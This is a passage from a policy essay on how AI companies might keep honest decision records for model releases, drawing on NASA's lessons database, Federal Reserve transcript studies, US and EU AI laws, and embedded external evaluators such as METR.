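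In 2002 and 2005, NASA told managers to contribute lessons throughout a project, for example at major milestones, but from 2007 it required them to do so only at the end. By the end, a project might have changed managers several times, and the auditors thought a new manager was unlikely to recover lessons from its early stages. One manager added that teams disband soon after a launch and that nobody funds writing lessons down. Decision records avoid some of these problems because people have to write them before they can proceed.

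More money did not reliably produce more lessons. From 2008 to 2010, NASA's Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 for the work and contributed five lessons, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 and contributed 35. Glenn also used its money to support agency-wide activities, so the comparison is unfair to it. But the Jet Propulsion Laboratory was the only center that contributed consistently, and it had its own internal process for collecting lessons.

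The most likely reason for the low use is that searching the database took a lot of effort and rarely turned up anything relevant. Six of NASA's ten centers also failed to link lessons to their engineering standards, so an engineer could follow a standard without coming across the accident that explained it. Low use doesn't prove that the database's contents were worthless, and the auditors didn't test whether it prevented any failures.

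To get people to reread its old records, an AI company could require any team proposing a release to attach the two or three most similar ones and state in writing which of the old reasons still apply. Someone outside the team should choose the records, because the team has an incentive to pick encouraging ones. People could still treat this as a formality, but a vague answer would be easier to spot than a false claim to have searched 900 entries.

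### What the Federal Reserve's members did when they knew

People may also write less honestly if they expect others to read the record. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to prepare the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased everything. In October 1993 most of them learned that typed transcripts still existed. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later applied the same rule to new ones.

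The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would replace real debate with "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) tested this by comparing how 19 members spoke in the four years before and after the discovery. The meetings had become more like a series of prepared speeches. When discussing what to do with interest rates, members used 30% more words and 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions.

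Publication may not have caused all of this. The economy changed over those years, and the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts, which could have removed short interjections. So Hansen and colleagues also compared members with more and less experience, reasoning that newcomers should react more strongly because they have more of a reputation to build. The less experienced members came better prepared to the discussion of the economy, citing more figures and covering a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion, they spoke less often, stuck to fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

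Hansen and colleagues judged that the better preparation mattered at least as much as the conformity, because other members became more likely to take up topics the newcomers had raised. This is reasonable evidence that the newcomers brought useful information, but it does not show that the committee set better interest rates. Hansen and colleagues report that an earlier study of the same change, Meade and Stasavage's *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), found that members became less inclined to disagree with the chairman.

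Ortiz and Rodrigo studied a longer period, using an index that estimates disagreement from the language of the meetings. The index averaged 0.43 before the change and 0.24 after it. Publication can't explain the whole decline, since the index had been falling since the early 1980s. The remaining disagreement seemed no less informative about future growth, although the estimates for the earlier period are too imprecise to be sure.

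The same study also gives a reason to record dissent. The committee publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting, and disagreement that appeared in the minutes but not in the vote reduced the error of growth forecasts by 4% to 6%. The committee's published growth projections and its stated view of the risks did not improve the forecasts. Setting interest rates is very different from releasing AI systems, but the result suggests that a company that records only its agreed conclusion may lose the most informative part of the discussion. A company may not need a word-for-word transcript, because after 1993 the minutes predicted growth better than the transcripts did.

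Fuller records let outsiders check the official version. A column from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, points out that the committee's public statements typically sound unanimous even though its debates rarely are. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024) used an AI model to compare the statements with the transcripts and also found more dissent in the transcripts.

Organizations usually delay publication to discourage guarded speech, but the Federal Reserve's members changed their behavior even with a five-year delay. Hansen and colleagues think that people worry mainly about their careers over that period. An AI company could protect candor better by publishing objections after a delay and omitting junior staff's names. The names would stay in the sealed original, where an authorized reader could still check them. Kevin Warsh sought a similar compromise in his 2014 review of the Bank of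 England's practice, which, according to the journalist Kathleen Hays, recommended more transparency along with protection for candid internal debate.

People can also hold the real discussion outside the recorded meeting. A former Federal Reserve governor recalled that the chairman used to visit governors individually in the week before a meeting to tell them which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues got stronger results when they left the governors out, so such visits probably don't explain their findings. But a company's record would not include any deal that managers made beforehand. If each person submitted a forecast and any objections before discussing the release, the company would have a record of at least some of what they thought.

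Some employees will still be afraid to sign an objection. US pilots and air traffic controllers can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before passing on the information. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI company could let an outside body receive objections on similar terms and add them to the record without names.

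### The fear of lawsuits

A company's lawyers may object that a frank record would help anyone who sues. In a US civil case, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. After a costly break-in, a jury might read "I wouldn't give it to anyone yet" and conclude that the company had been reckless. The worry is reasonable, because jurors are probably as prone to outcome bias as anyone else.

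Refusing to keep records protects a company less than it seems to. Lawyers can also ask for emails and chat messages, and a court can punish a company that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. Without a proper record, a company would have to explain its reasons through scattered messages and the memories of people who already know the outcome.

A good record can also help a careful company defend itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obey AI regulations. Under that standard, a company would want to show what it knew, which precautions it considered and why it rejected some of them. The same record would hurt a company that had dismissed a sound warning, which gives the public a reason to want such records and some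 managers a reason to avoid them.

Lawmakers could prevent part of the record from being used in lawsuits. US law prevents people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, although much of the factual material behind them remains available. Similar protection might suit a lessons document, in which staff speculate about what they should have done. Protecting the decision record would be harder to justify, because lawsuits are sometimes the only way to make such documents public. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced American tobacco companies to release millions of pages of documents, and historians can now compare what those companies knew with what they told the public.

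Courts are a slow check, however. They usually act after someone has suffered harm, and a settlement can keep the documents secret.

### What the law requires

A company with no legal duty to keep its history can stop whenever money is short. *Forget the Past?* (2015), an article on corporate archives, points out that companies, unlike governments and universities, treat archives as optional spending. It lists IBM, Texas Instruments and Target among the companies that closed their archives or cut them severely.

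The EU comes closest to requiring a decision record. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to send the EU's AI Office a report before they put a model on the market. They must explain why they consider the risks acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, and how they decided to proceed. They must also log changes to their safety framework, with dates and reasons, and keep key documents for at least ten years.

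These duties cover several parts of the Heron record, including the threshold, the reasons and what would change the decision. But the code doesn't require companies to record dissent in the dissenter's own words or give a probability for each harm. The full report goes to the AI Office, while the public may get only a summary. As Martino Lena objected, companies can still leave out many of the smaller choices, such as when to stop testing.

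California's SB 53 emphasizes publication more. Large developers must publish a safety framework and explain any material change to it within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarizes their assessment of catastrophic risks. They may black out sensitive passages, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what they removed and why. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

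Two other provisions of SB 53 are directly relevant to retold histories. The law bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects employees who report certain dangers. A company could probably still call an old decision "outsized caution", since that is a judgment, but a false claim about what its tests had found would be legally riskier.

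New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and takes effect in 2027, is broadly similar. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers.

Neither state requires companies to publish the argument that led to a release. Anthropic has proposed further duties, including a risk report at least every six months and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, according to The Decoder. It also wants a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies cannot pick the most lenient one.

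### Evaluators inside the company

Even a long public report can leave out something important. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) welcomed this as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily complete. She argued that a company's account of its own incidents is incomplete even when nobody is lying, because an employee decides where it ends.

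Amodei proposed *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November he wanted legislation to require them.

Embedded evaluators could check a decision record in ways a later reader can't, by attending the meeting, asking dissenters whether the record gives their real objections, and looking for decisions that nobody recorded. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promised that evaluators would be able to follow decisions about how it builds and deploys models, but acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

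Access during development matters because many important decisions come before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is sound. Companies should therefore keep a decision record when they first let staff or automated agents use a model, rather than waiting for the public launch.

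In October 2026 Anthropic gave this kind of access to a team from METR. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR can see more than the public and will publish its conclusions.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasizes that Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasizes that the company can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. These accounts can both be true, and the arrangement still improves on METR's earlier review, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely. Readers could judge the removals better if METR marked each one and gave its general reason, as SB 53 requires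 of companies that redact parts of their own reports.

Critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal connections to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

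The objection about authority is the strongest. An evaluator who can only publish cannot stop a release, and a company that dislikes the results can end the arrangement unless a law requires it. METR's small staff is less of a problem for checking records, because they can check a random sample. If one record in ten leaves out a serious objection, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including at least one such record. The evaluators would still need to talk to the people who were there to recognize the omission.

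Personal ties could make evaluators too generous when they interpret a decision. These ties matter less for factual questions, such as whether the record contains the threshold that was in force. Using several evaluators would also help, and Anthropic is working with Accenture, SecureBio and METR. But Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, so Accenture will have a large commercial interest in keeping the relationship.

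OpenAI's account of its agreements with outside assessors shows why the exact wording of a promise is worth keeping. On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. It said these fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had promised to work with independent evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and thought the agreements might well satisfy the accord. But they fell short of Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. Mowshowitz could point this out because the pledge was public and dated.
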